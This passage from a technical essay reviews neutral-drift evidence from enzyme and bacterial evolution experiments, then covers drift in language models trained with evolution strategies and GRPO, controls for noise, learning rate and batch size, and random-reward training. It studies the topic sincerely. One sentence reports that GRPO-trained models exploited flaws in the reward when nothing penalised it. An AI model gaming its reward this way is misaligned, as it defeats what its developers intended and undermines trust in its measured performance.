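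Much of the change was not specific to any substrate. Bloom and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the patterns that explained most of the variation. The largest pattern explained 62% of the variance and had the same sign on all six substrates, including the one under selection, which means that some enzymes had become better on all of them and others worse. The second pattern, which explained only 20%, was a clear shift towards substrates with fused rings and away from substrates with a different structure, or the reverse.

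If the experimenters had measured only one of the five substrates, a fourfold gain would have looked like movement towards that target, even though much of it may have been a general improvement. To correct for this, a network experiment can also measure nearness to unrelated behaviours and subtract their average change from the change for the target.

Enzymes with more mutations had changed more in activity, but the correlation was weak (0.22 across all six substrates). The activities of the five enzymes with a mutation close to the pocket where the substrate binds had typically changed by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.4 for the rest. The correlation also implies that the enzymes had not yet drifted long enough to lose all resemblance to their parent, and Bloom and colleagues expect longer drift to produce larger changes.

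They conclude that drift leaves enzymes poised to evolve new functions, but they did not evolve the enzymes any further. An enzyme with four times the activity starts out better at the new reaction, but it does not necessarily need fewer mutations to become very good at it. The number of mutations needed is closer to what nearness means for a network.

### Drifting first and screening for the target afterwards

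In *Applying neutral drift to the directed molecular evolution of a β-glucuronidase*, Smith, Hale and Neylon (2011) worked with an enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli* that cuts one kind of sugar off other molecules. They chose a new function in advance, which was cutting off a different sugar, galactose. They then let the enzyme drift under selection for its old function and screened the survivors for the new one.

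Matsumura and Ellington had already reached this target by direct selection. Over three rounds, they screened 34,500 bacterial colonies and found a variant with four substitutions (changes of a single amino acid) that was more than a hundred times as active on galactose as the original. Further searching found nothing better, even though natural enzymes for galactose are about ten times better than this variant. Smith and colleagues hoped that drift would produce many different starting points for selection, some of which could lead to a better enzyme.

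They grew the bacteria on plates with a dye that turns a colony blue if its enzyme still does the old job. In each round, they mutated the gene and kept the blue colonies. After four rounds, they moved the collection of variants, called a library, to plates with a second dye that turns a colony blue if its enzyme does the new job. At a low mutation rate, the survivors were all copies of the original enzyme, and at a much higher rate, fewer than 10% of the colonies stayed blue.

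Three such experiments produced eight distinct variants with more of the new activity. Each had a substitution at one of four sites, all of which direct selection had already found. When Smith and colleagues put two of these substitutions into the original enzyme one at a time, colonies carrying the enzyme turned about as blue as those of the drifted variants. So the original enzyme could reach a weak form of the target activity with a single mutation and no drift. Drift may still have contributed, because one drifted variant was six times as active on galactose in solution as the original, while its key substitution alone only doubled the activity.

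The best variant from direct selection also had a substitution that damages the old function. None of the drifted variants had it, because the experimenters discarded colonies that had lost the old function. The substitution appeared only when Smith and colleagues recombined pieces of five improved variants and screened directly for the new activity. That one round yielded the same four substitutions that direct selection had produced.

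Smith and colleagues judged drift to be no more efficient than direct selection. They screened between about 13,000 and 25,500 colonies per experiment, including the drift rounds. Direct selection had taken 34,500 but produced a far better enzyme. The comparison is loose, because they did not put an undrifted library through the same screen and relied instead on another laboratory's results from a decade earlier. They also reviewed two other drift experiments on enzymes and found that most of the mutations were again at sites known from conventional selection. Gupta and Tawfik, who ran one of those experiments, had argued, however, that drift finds improved variants more efficiently.

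Library size seems to have been critical. The successful experiments carried at least 800 variants from round to round. When Smith and colleagues tried fewer than 600, they found no improved variants. One failure does not establish a threshold, but even the larger libraries contained only one to three distinct improved variants after four rounds, so a small library could easily contain none. For the same reason, a null result from a handful of drifted networks would be weak evidence.

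Two of the drifted variants that passed as neutral were roughly twenty times less efficient at the old job than the original enzyme when measured in solution, even though their colonies had looked just as blue. The original enzyme with only their shared key substitution was similarly inefficient. It had about the same top speed as the unmodified enzyme but needed about 27 times as much substrate to reach half of it. The plates contained so much substrate that this hardly mattered, which may explain why the colonies looked the same.

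Training accuracy can hide damage in the same way. A network can still classify every training example correctly while assigning much lower probabilities to its answers. An experimenter who holds accuracy constant may therefore miss considerable damage, and holding the loss constant is a stricter constraint.

Smith and colleagues found one advantage of drift, which is that researchers can screen a single library for several targets. They screened theirs on five other sugars and found three variants that cut xylose better than the original enzyme. Two of the three shared no mutations with the variants from an earlier, more targeted search for xylose activity. But the original enzyme already cut xylose weakly, and none of the drifted variants did any better on three sugars that the original could not cut at all.

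### Restarting evolution from frozen ancestors

If experimenters have kept samples from every stage, they can use a replay experiment to find out when the variants in a library became promising. Screening the library after four rounds does not show this.

The best-known replay comes from the long-term evolution experiment that Richard Lenski's laboratory has run since 1988. Twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one clone, receive a small amount of glucose each day. Their medium also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. After some 31,000 generations, or about 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use the citrate. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no other population had done so after another 20 years.

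Citrate use might have depended on one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it more likely to evolve. To test these explanations, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, revived samples that the laboratory had frozen every 500 generations. They restarted evolution from clones from different generations and counted how often citrate use evolved again. Clones from later generations should succeed more often if earlier mutations had made the trait more likely, but the clone's age should make no difference if a single rare mutation was responsible.

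Later clones did succeed more often. The review *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reports that the replays used clones from 16 points in the population's history, and only those from generation 20,000 onwards evolved the trait again. The early failures are convincing because the search was so large. Blount's dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), reports no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. Nobody can test that many networks, and ten training runs without a success only rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 26%.

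The same design works for networks if the experimenter saves checkpoints during training and starts new runs from each one. But replays alone cannot show that drift caused the change. The bacteria were adapting to glucose throughout, and a network may also still be learning between two checkpoints, so a rising success rate shows only that something in the history mattered.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, took a closer look at that history with a transplant. They built a piece of DNA that switches on the gene for taking up citrate, which is the first step towards using it, and inserted it into the ancestor and into strains from many later generations. They then grew each altered strain in competition with a copy of itself that carried an empty insert. The result is the value of the same mutation against different genetic backgrounds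 along the lineage that eventually succeeded:

| Strains | Effect of the citrate mutation on fitness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| 29,000 generations onwards | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The potential for citrate use fell and then recovered. The mutation was slightly useful at the outset, became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, and then became useful again. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 evolved strains that Leon and colleagues added to their main comparison, and in five it reduced fitness by more than 20%. They suspect that a mutation in a gene called *nadR*, which affects the cell's central metabolism, made the citrate mutation harmful. All twelve populations have acquired mutations in *nadR*,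 which may help to explain why the other eleven have never evolved citrate use.

Competition also held citrate use back. In the early generations, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave an advantage of much more than 1.7%, so any cell that began to use citrate would have lost out to its neighbours before it could improve. By generation 29,000, gains on glucose had become so small that an advantage of 2.4% was among the largest available, which partly explains why the mutation succeeded so late. Blount concluded in 2011 that earlier mutations raised the rate at which cells acquire citrate use, whereas Leon and colleagues put more weight on what happens to cells afterwards.

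In other experiments, researchers starved *E. coli* but left citrate available as a potential food source, and fully citrate-using strains appeared within about eight weeks. Leon and colleagues think that such conditions outweigh the effects of history, because a cell that cannot use citrate cannot multiply at all. Similarly, in a network experiment, if the fine-tuning rewards the target strongly enough, drifted and undrifted models may both reach it so quickly that any difference between them is hard to detect.

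Long training on a new task can also hide differences. Blount and colleagues describe an experiment that took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and moved them to another sugar, maltose. At first, the clones differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, although no one had selected them on it. After 1,000 generations on maltose, their fitness had largely converged. Comparing only the end points would have suggested that their histories hardly mattered, so a network experiment should record progress during fine-tuning as well as the final score.

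Performance at the restart doesn't reliably predict later success either. The same review describes a replay of two competing lineages in another of the twelve populations. The lineage that eventually won had been less fit than its rival early on, but it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations because of an interaction between mutations in two places in its genome. This supports the idea that a model's current score may not reflect its potential, but it doesn't show that neutral drift creates that potential.

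### Switching neutral moves off

Living cells will always acquire some neutral mutations, but a simulation can forbid them. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, did this with a model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning. The target is a rule f that turns n inputs, each +1 or −1, into an output of +1 or −1. The evolving organism is a candidate rule r, and its performance on s random inputs is

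Perf(r) = (1/s) Σ f(xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

which is 1 if the two rules always agree, −1 if they never do, and 0 if they agree half the time.

In each generation, the program makes small changes to the current candidate and measures the performance of each altered version on 1,000 inputs. A change counts as beneficial if it raises performance by at least 0.01, harmful if it lowers performance by more than 0.01, and neutral otherwise. The program picks a beneficial change at random, or a neutral change if none are beneficial. In the control version, it accepts only beneficial changes and stops when it finds none.

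Banning neutral moves had a large effect on majority, a rule that outputs +1 when at least half of the relevant inputs are +1. With neutral moves, runs improved steadily on problems of up to 30 inputs, and 60% of runs succeeded at 50 inputs. Without them, 60% succeeded at 10 inputs and none at 20 or more.

For parity, which outputs +1 when an odd number of the chosen inputs are +1, no run succeeded at any size without neutral moves, and even with them none succeeded beyond five inputs. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so every wrong candidate has a true performance of zero, even if its chosen inputs differ from the target's by only one. Performance therefore doesn't show which candidates are closer to the target. With five inputs there are only 32 candidates, so a blind search soon finds the right one, but with 20 there are more than a million.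 Neutral moves can carry a search across a plateau to a slope on the other side, but they are of little use if the target is a single point on a huge plateau.

Two other kinds of rule gave mixed results. One requires every condition in a set to hold, the other requires at least one to hold, and a condition can be that an input is −1. With the ban, the success rate at 10 inputs fell from 80% to 40% for the first kind and rose from 40% to 80% for the second. Fidalgo and Ye say they ran only five trials for each restricted version, so these changes could easily be due to chance. The failure on majority is convincing despite the small number of trials, because it occurred at three sizes.

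The experiment still does not isolate neutral drift. It counts a change that improves performance by 0.009 as neutral, so the ban on neutral changes also removed small improvements, which a search for a majority rule may depend on. The measurements are also noisy. If two candidates disagree on a tenth of all inputs, the difference in their measured performance has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the margin that separates beneficial from neutral. Finally, the control version stops when it finds no beneficial change, so it has less time to search. A fairer control would keep its current candidate and try new changes, as the single lineages of P450 did after a failure.

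Work on evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by mutation and selection, gives further reason for caution. Designers sometimes add redundancy, so that many encodings stand for the same solution and the search can drift among them. Knowles and Watson (2002) dispute several of the claimed benefits and argue that random redundancy cannot be generally useful for optimisation. Such redundancy appeared to make the search worse on most of their test problems. In *A Study of Redundancy and Neutrality in Evolutionary Optimization*, Correia (2015) still described a lack of consensus.

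Random redundancy might not help because, if the neighbours of each encoding are a random sample of other solutions, drifting to a new encoding only draws another sample. A search could get the same variety by taking larger random steps. This suggests a further control for networks, which is to add random noise of the same size as the drift to the undrifted model and measure how close the result is to the target. If it is as close as the drifted model at the same loss, drifting through the neutral set had no advantage over a single random jump.

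### From mutation to gradient descent

Evolution and gradient training differ most in the source of random changes. An enzyme can mutate at any site, and selection acts on the mutation afterwards, whereas minibatch noise hardly moves a network along many of the flat directions. The closest counterpart to the enzyme experiments is to add random steps to a network and undo those that raise the loss. A positive result would show that drift can bring a network near a target, but not that ordinary training produces the same drift.

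The steps also differ in size. A single substitution can double an enzyme's activity on a new substrate, while a network drifts through tiny changes to millions of weights, most of which have little effect on any given target. We therefore can't apply the figures from biology directly to networks, or use them to judge whether 600 networks would be too few or 800 would be enough.

In the enzyme experiments, researchers search through thousands of variants and keep the best. A developer who trains one large model should expect a typical result. On most substrates in the P450 experiment, the typical drifted enzyme was little better than its parent.

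Once the objective changes, gradient descent has an advantage over drift because fine-tuning can pass through parameter settings that perform badly on the original task. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' enzyme could not acquire the substitution that damaged its old function while they selected for that function, but the substitution appeared as soon as they selected for the new one. Fine-tuning may therefore easily reach a target that neutral drift cannot approach, whether or not the model has drifted first.

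Drift strengthened enzyme activities that were already present but weak, such as cutting xylose, but produced no activity on the sugars that the original enzyme could not cut. Networks may well be different, but a behaviour that the baseline model already shows weakly looks like a better first target than one it never shows.

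## Drift measured in training, and controls for noise and learning rate

Evolution strategies come closer to mutation and selection than any other method used to train large language models, and the clearest measurement of drift so far comes from training with them. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both with evolution strategies and with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and gradient steps make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Both methods brought the model to similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved its parameters about a hundred times as far.

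### Similar accuracy at very different distances

The model learned four tasks in turn, from 200 questions each. The first was Countdown, in which it combines given numbers to reach a target, followed by mathematics and chemistry, and then BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Evolution strategies ran for 100 steps per task. In separate runs on Countdown alone, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO.

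For the first 100 steps, the random-walk formula with the settings given earlier predicts

‖Δθ‖² ≈ (0.00075)² × 100 × 4.02 × 10⁹ / 30 ≈ 7,540

The square root is about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. Nobody fitted any constant to get this agreement, and it holds at the later checkpoints too:

| After training on | Predicted distance | Measured, evolution strategies | Measured, GRPO | MMLU, evolution strategies | MMLU, GRPO |
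|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8% | 78.3% |

MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which the original model scored 77.5%.

Learning accounts for hardly any of the distance the weights moved. In the linear version of Hoy and colleagues' theory, the expected step along the gradient is at most α long, however informative the scores are, so a hundred steps contain at most 0.075 of movement along the gradient, within a total of 87. The rest was spread across nearly all the weights, with only 2% to 4% ending within 0.00001 of their original value, compared with about 88% under GRPO.

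The large weight matrices, which hold nearly all the parameters, each followed the formula to within 10%. The exceptions were the gains of the normalisation layers, which are short lists of multipliers that rescale signals inside the network. In a 500-step run on a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, most of these gains moved quickly at first and had covered 90% of their final displacement by about step 130. A random walk levels off like this where the loss curves upwards, so the measurement also shows roughly where the loss is not flat.

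### Neutral for one task only

Scores on the current task cannot restrain drift that affects only other abilities, and the side effects on those abilities were mixed. By the end of the sequence, MMLU accuracy had fallen by 3.7 points with evolution strategies and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each round of training changed the model's output probabilities on the three tasks it was not training on. This off-task change, relative to the change on the trained task, averaged 0.53 with evolution strategies and 0.23 with GRPO. The averages are over three seeds, and the standard deviation with evolution strategies was 0.41, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

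The clearest sign that the drift was not neutral in general is that models trained with evolution strategies got worse at tasks they had already learned. Llama-3.2-3B reached 37.4% on Countdown with evolution strategies, then fell to 20.3% as it learned the other three tasks. With GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. These figures come from a single run of each method, but Qwen showed the same pattern over three seeds, falling from 74.5% to 64.9% with evolution strategies and rising from 69.2% to 70.5% with GRPO. An experimenter who wants neutral drift therefore has to choose a loss to hold level that covers every ability the model is supposed to keep.

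Before any training on chemistry, Qwen's chemistry accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.5% with evolution strategies but fell from 62.8% to 61.6% with GRPO. Both models had by then trained on the same two tasks. The gain looks like the kind of nearness the hypothesis predicts, but it may have come from better transfer from those tasks under evolution strategies rather than from drift. BoolQ accuracy did not show a similar gain.

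One run in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) was close to a drift arm, though not by design. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies was near its best accuracy after about 200 steps, and further steps added almost nothing. But its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, kept falling, to about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and spread of the parameter changes, though their evidence on forgetting comes from one model, one training task and one other benchmark.

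Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that explanation. In four models, evolution strategies moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their other abilities. When they trained a reasoning model on mathematics with evolution strategies, its average score on four benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 42.9% to 44.0%, compared with 45.6% after training with GRPO. They think the earlier model had overfitted a small training set.

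Overfitting can't fully explain the forgetting. Hoy and colleagues also moved their model in random directions, and its accuracy on MMLU and IFEval fell about as much as when they moved it the same distance along the direction evolution strategies had taken. A random direction isn't fitted to any training set, so distance alone can reduce accuracy. A cleaner test would run evolution strategies with random numbers in place of the scores. The model would then drift just as far without learning anything, and any forgetting would have to come from the drift.

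### Better comparisons than one method against another

Comparing evolution strategies as the drift arm with GRPO as the control does not isolate drift, because the two methods differ in many other ways. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, evolution strategies used about 3.7 times as much computation. GRPO's learning rate fell steadily during training, while the step size of evolution strategies stayed constant. The two methods also pursue slightly different objectives. Evolution strategies raise the average score of many perturbed copies of a model, which favours parameter settings that still score well when perturbed. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives this difference as the main explanation for why GRPO tended to exploit flaws in the reward when nothing penalised it, while evolution strategies did not. If the high-drift arm ended up further from a bad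 behaviour, the difference in objectives, rather than drift, could be the reason.

Even the match in accuracy between evolution strategies and GRPO does not hold across studies. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues report 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. The results evidently depend heavily on tuning and implementation.

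A better comparison stays within evolution strategies and varies N, the number of noisy copies per step. In Hoy and colleagues' theory, the expected learning step does not depend on N, but the variance of the random part is proportional to 1/N. Cutting N from 64 to 16 should therefore double the distance drifted without changing the average direction of learning. Ba and colleagues ran this comparison to find out how small N can be. After 300 steps on a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model had a training reward of 0.900 with 16 copies and 0.903 with 64. For a half-billion-parameter model, the rewards were 0.494 and 0.529. At the larger size, an experimenter could compare two runs with about a twofold difference in drift and almost the same reward. The runs would still differ in the number of answers scored and in how much noise they receive along curved directions.

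Another option is to undo part of the drift afterwards. Ba and colleagues reset every weight that had changed by less than a threshold, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had reset a very large share of the weights. One could then compare the models with and without the reset, which have learned about the same amount. However, the reset removes only part of the drift. In one model, a threshold of 0.0015 reset 92% of the changed weights but shortened the total displacement by only about a third. The remaining changes are close in size to the largest steps expected from a random walk, so many of them are probably drift too.

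### Controls for ordinary training

In gradient training, which most developers use, the experimenter has to separate drift from learning, noise and the pulls described earlier. No single control separates it from all three.

The simplest control is a copy of the starting model that receives no further training. Comparing it with a copy that is trained further gives the combined effect of learning, random movement and systematic pulls. There is something to explain only if the trained copy is nearer to the target, and this control can't be used to determine which of the three brought it there.

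Large batches reduce the noise without changing the average gradient. The variance of the minibatch gradient is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so going from 64 examples to 1,024 at the same learning rate cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter. A difference in nearness between small and large batches then suggests that noise is the cause. But noise produces both random movement and the pull towards flatter settings, and large batches weaken both, so this comparison can't separate them. Large batches also use 16 times as many examples per step, so both arms should reuse the same fixed data. Otherwise the control arm will have trained on more distinct examples.

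The experimenter can isolate the random movement by adding it directly. Both arms train with large batches, but after each step the experimenter also shifts the drift arm's weights by a small random amount, along flat directions only. The size of these shifts can match the drift in an ordinary small-batch run. Because the shifts average to zero, they can't push the model towards any particular target. They can still move it up the side of a valley, which can set off a pull towards flatter regions, so the experimenter should track curvature in both arms.

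A third arm receives noise of the same size in random directions, to test whether it matters that the movement follows the neutral set. The two kinds of noise differ very little. If the flat noise in a classifier with 22 million weights avoids the 1,000 steepest directions, random noise puts only 1,000/22,000,000 of its squared length, or about 0.005%, into those directions. If the random arm ends up nearer to the target, that small part is responsible, most likely because it damaged the model. To check for this, one can reduce the random noise until both arms have the same loss and measure again.

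The last control is a cooldown, which lowers the learning rate to zero before any measurement. During training, noise keeps the model slightly up the sides of the valley. Let v be the variance of single-example gradients along a direction with curvature h. The noise in each update then has variance η²v/B, and the formula for a confined walk gives the displacement a variance of about ηv/(2hB). This raises the loss by

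½h × ηv/(2hB) = ηv/(4B)

on average, for each curved direction. As η falls to zero, the displacement across the valley disappears, while most of the displacement along the flat directions remains. Without a cooldown, a measurement of nearness mixes the two, and the arm with the most noise looks the most unstable.

Every arm needs the same cooldown, including the copy that gets no other training, because the model still learns a little during it. The arms should also have the same loss after the cooldown, when the temporary effect of the noise has gone. Hoy and colleagues' comparison lacks this control, because evolution strategies kept taking full-sized steps until the end.

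### Estimating the flat directions

Injecting noise along flat directions requires finding them. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, so it is easier to find the steep directions and avoid them:

1. Choose the loss that should stay level and a varied set of examples on which to measure it. A direction can be flat on a hundred examples and steep on the next hundred.
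2. To measure curvature along a direction v, compute the gradient at θ and again at θ + cv, where c is small. The difference divided by c is approximately Hv, so there is no need to write down H.
3. Start with a random v and repeatedly replace it with Hv, rescaled to length one. Each round stretches the steepest component most, so v turns towards the steepest direction. Remove that component and repeat to find the next one. Standard methods such as the Lanczos algorithm do this more efficiently.
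4. Add the current gradient to the collection, because a direction can have no curvature and still slope. Make the collected directions perpendicular to one another, with length one, and store them as the columns of a matrix U.
5. Draw random noise ε and remove its steep part: ε_flat = ε − UUᵀε.
6. Add the result to the weights and check the loss on fresh examples. Recompute U every so often, because the flat directions turn as the model moves.

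Step 6 matters because many slightly curved directions can together raise the loss noticeably. Noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate raises the loss by about ½s² times the sum of all the remaining curvatures. In a network with 22 million weights and an average remaining curvature of only 0.001, that sum is 22,000, so noise with s = 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.011, even though each direction looks flat on its own. One can estimate the sum in advance by averaging zᵀHz over several vectors z whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, then subtracting the curvatures of the directions already removed.

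If the loss rises by more than the tolerance τ, the experimenter can remove more directions, take smaller steps, or reject the step and keep the old weights. The experimenter can also lower the loss with a few repair steps of gradient descent, as in Huang and colleagues' walks. Repair steps reintroduce some learning, so the control arm should get the same number of them.

Storage limits how many directions can be kept. At four bytes per weight, one direction takes up 88 megabytes for the 22-million-weight classifier but 16 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter language model, and a hundred directions for the language model would need 1.6 terabytes. A crude alternative for large models is to add noise only to the big weight matrices and leave out the normalisation gains, which failed to drift freely in Hoy and colleagues' runs. But a matrix can follow the random-walk formula just because its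 noise outweighs the learning, and MMLU accuracy fell while those matrices drifted, so the check on fresh examples is essential here.

### Why the learning rate is a poor treatment

Raising the learning rate looks like an easy way to get more drift, but it changes several things at once. For plain SGD with a fixed number of steps, these are the direct effects of doubling it:

| Quantity | Effect of doubling η |
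|---|---|
| Movement down a given slope, per step | doubles |
| Variance of the noise, per step | quadruples |
| Steepest curvature at which training is stable | halves |
| Shrinkage from weight decay, per step | doubles |

Each step multiplies a displacement by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so the displacement grows if h is greater than 2/η. This means training cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or 200 at a rate of 0.01. The high-rate arm may therefore end up in a different, flatter part of the landscape. If models there happen to be nearer to the target, the experiment will give a positive result even without drift.

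If the learning rate is doubled, halving the number of steps equalises the movement down the slopes, but the noise still accumulates twice the variance and the limit on curvature still differs. Kunin and colleagues also showed that a higher learning rate does not reliably increase drift. A positive result from changing the learning rate alone would have too many possible explanations to count as evidence for neutral drift.

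### Separating noise from step size

Varying the batch size along with the learning rate helps to separate these explanations. Under plain SGD, the noise accumulated along a direction over T steps has variance

T × η²v/B = (ηT) × (η/B) × v

The first factor, ηT, is the amount of learning, or what Skriloff calls reach. For a given amount of learning, the noise depends on η/B, the noise scale. Halving the learning rate and the batch size while doubling the number of steps should leave the amount of learning and the noise unchanged.

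This suggests a grid of four arms with the same reach:

| | B = 128 | B = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.05 | noise scale 0.00039 | noise scale 0.00020 |
| η = 0.1 | noise scale 0.00078 | noise scale 0.00039 |

Two of the arms have the same noise scale but different learning rates. If these two end up equally close to the target, and one of the other two ends up closer and the other farther away, noise is the likely cause. If closeness depends on the learning rate instead, step size or the limit on curvature is a better explanation. The noise-scale relation assumes small steps and batches that are a small share of the data. It breaks down when the learning rate η is close to the stability limit, and a batch that contains the whole dataset has no sampling noise.

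Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes how the effect of noise depends on the batch size B. It divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Where noise dominates the gradient, that typical size is itself proportional to 1/√B, so the batch size cancels out and noise moves each weight by an amount of order η per step. A larger batch then mainly strengthens the learning signal, and η must grow with √B instead of B to keep the balance between signal and noise. Enlarging the batch under Adam may therefore do very little to suppress drift.

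Adam also magnifies small gradients. A weight whose gradients are a thousand times smaller than another's can still move about as far per step. When a nearly flat direction lines up with individual weights, Adam may therefore produce much more drift along it than SGD would, though neither optimizer moves the weights along a direction with no gradient.

Normalisation layers cause a different problem. If you double all the weights that feed into such a layer, its output stays the same, because the layer divides the scale out again. The gradient halves, though, and since the weights are now twice as long, the same learning rate turns them through only a quarter of the angle. What matters is η/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and this length changes during training. Gradient steps lengthen the vector and weight decay shortens it. Under SGD, the two effects balance when each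 step turns the weights through an angle of about

√(2ηγ)

where γ is the strength of weight decay. The batch size has dropped out here as well. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians per step, for large and small batches alike. A larger batch makes more of that turning useful, but the weights keep turning just as fast. Reaching the balance can take thousands of steps, so a run that starts with a new learning rate may spend most of its time adjusting.

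Measuring the drift in each arm is safer than inferring it from settings such as learning rate and batch size. The record should include how far the weights moved, how much of that movement was along flat directions, the length of the weight vectors, and the loss after a cooldown. If the two arms drifted equally far, the experiment can't test the hypothesis, even if their settings differed.

### Random rewards

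Reinforcement learning with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy rather than just make its parameters drift, even though the rewards contain no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

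Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that this amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code that it never runs, and random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this tendency, often did not improve.

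Other researchers disagree about the cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal, though it does make the model's answers less varied. They also found gains in Llama and QwQ models, and suggest that random rewards do less harm to a model that already answers well, because fewer of its wrong answers can be rewarded by luck. The model may also have seen the test before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training with spurious rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. The review describes the cause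 of the gains as an open question.

Contamination can't explain the most recent results, because the problems were newly generated arithmetic. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main training, and the other from shortly after the start of the next stage, which uses more carefully selected data. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. One run of the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%, while no run of the earlier one ended above 9.5%.

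That pattern, with a modest average and a few runs far above it, resembles a random walk that starts near a large target. GRPO moves the weights along the gradients of the log-probabilities of the model's own answers, each multiplied by that answer's reward relative to the group. When the rewards are random, these updates average approximately zero, but their variance is greatest along the directions that change the model's answers most. Like minibatch noise, they cause no movement along a direction that leaves every answer's probability unchanged. The walk is therefore far from neutral, because random rewards move the model mainly along directions that change its answers.

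The prompts also supply information. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards still raised one checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every evaluation. A random-reward control could therefore use random tokens without the instruction to remove this source of learning, although GRPO would still act on the model's existing tendencies.

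Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model can easily learn, which seems a better use for them. In their example, two checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems. When trained with the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Models with the same score can evidently differ a great deal in how near they are to a skill. However, the two checkpoints come from different points in ordinary training, so learning is a more likely cause of this difference than drift.

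Random rewards are much easier to interpret with evolution strategies. If random numbers replace the scores, the model follows the random walk on level ground described earlier. Its tendencies do not influence the movement, because the calculation does not use the gradients of its answers. This is equivalent to the arm with noise in random directions, but adding that noise directly takes much less computation because it does not require generating or scoring answers.

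## Choosing target behaviours and showing that they are out of reach

Once two groups of runs differ only in drift, the experimenter needs a target behaviour to compare them by how near they are to it, and evidence that gradient descent does not reach that behaviour from the undrifted model. The reason gradient descent fails also matters, because drift can get a model past some obstacles but not others.

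### Three obstacles

Gradient descent can fail to reach a behaviour because the objective gives no signal towards it, because the signal is too small to use, or because a region of higher loss lies between the current network and the behaviour.

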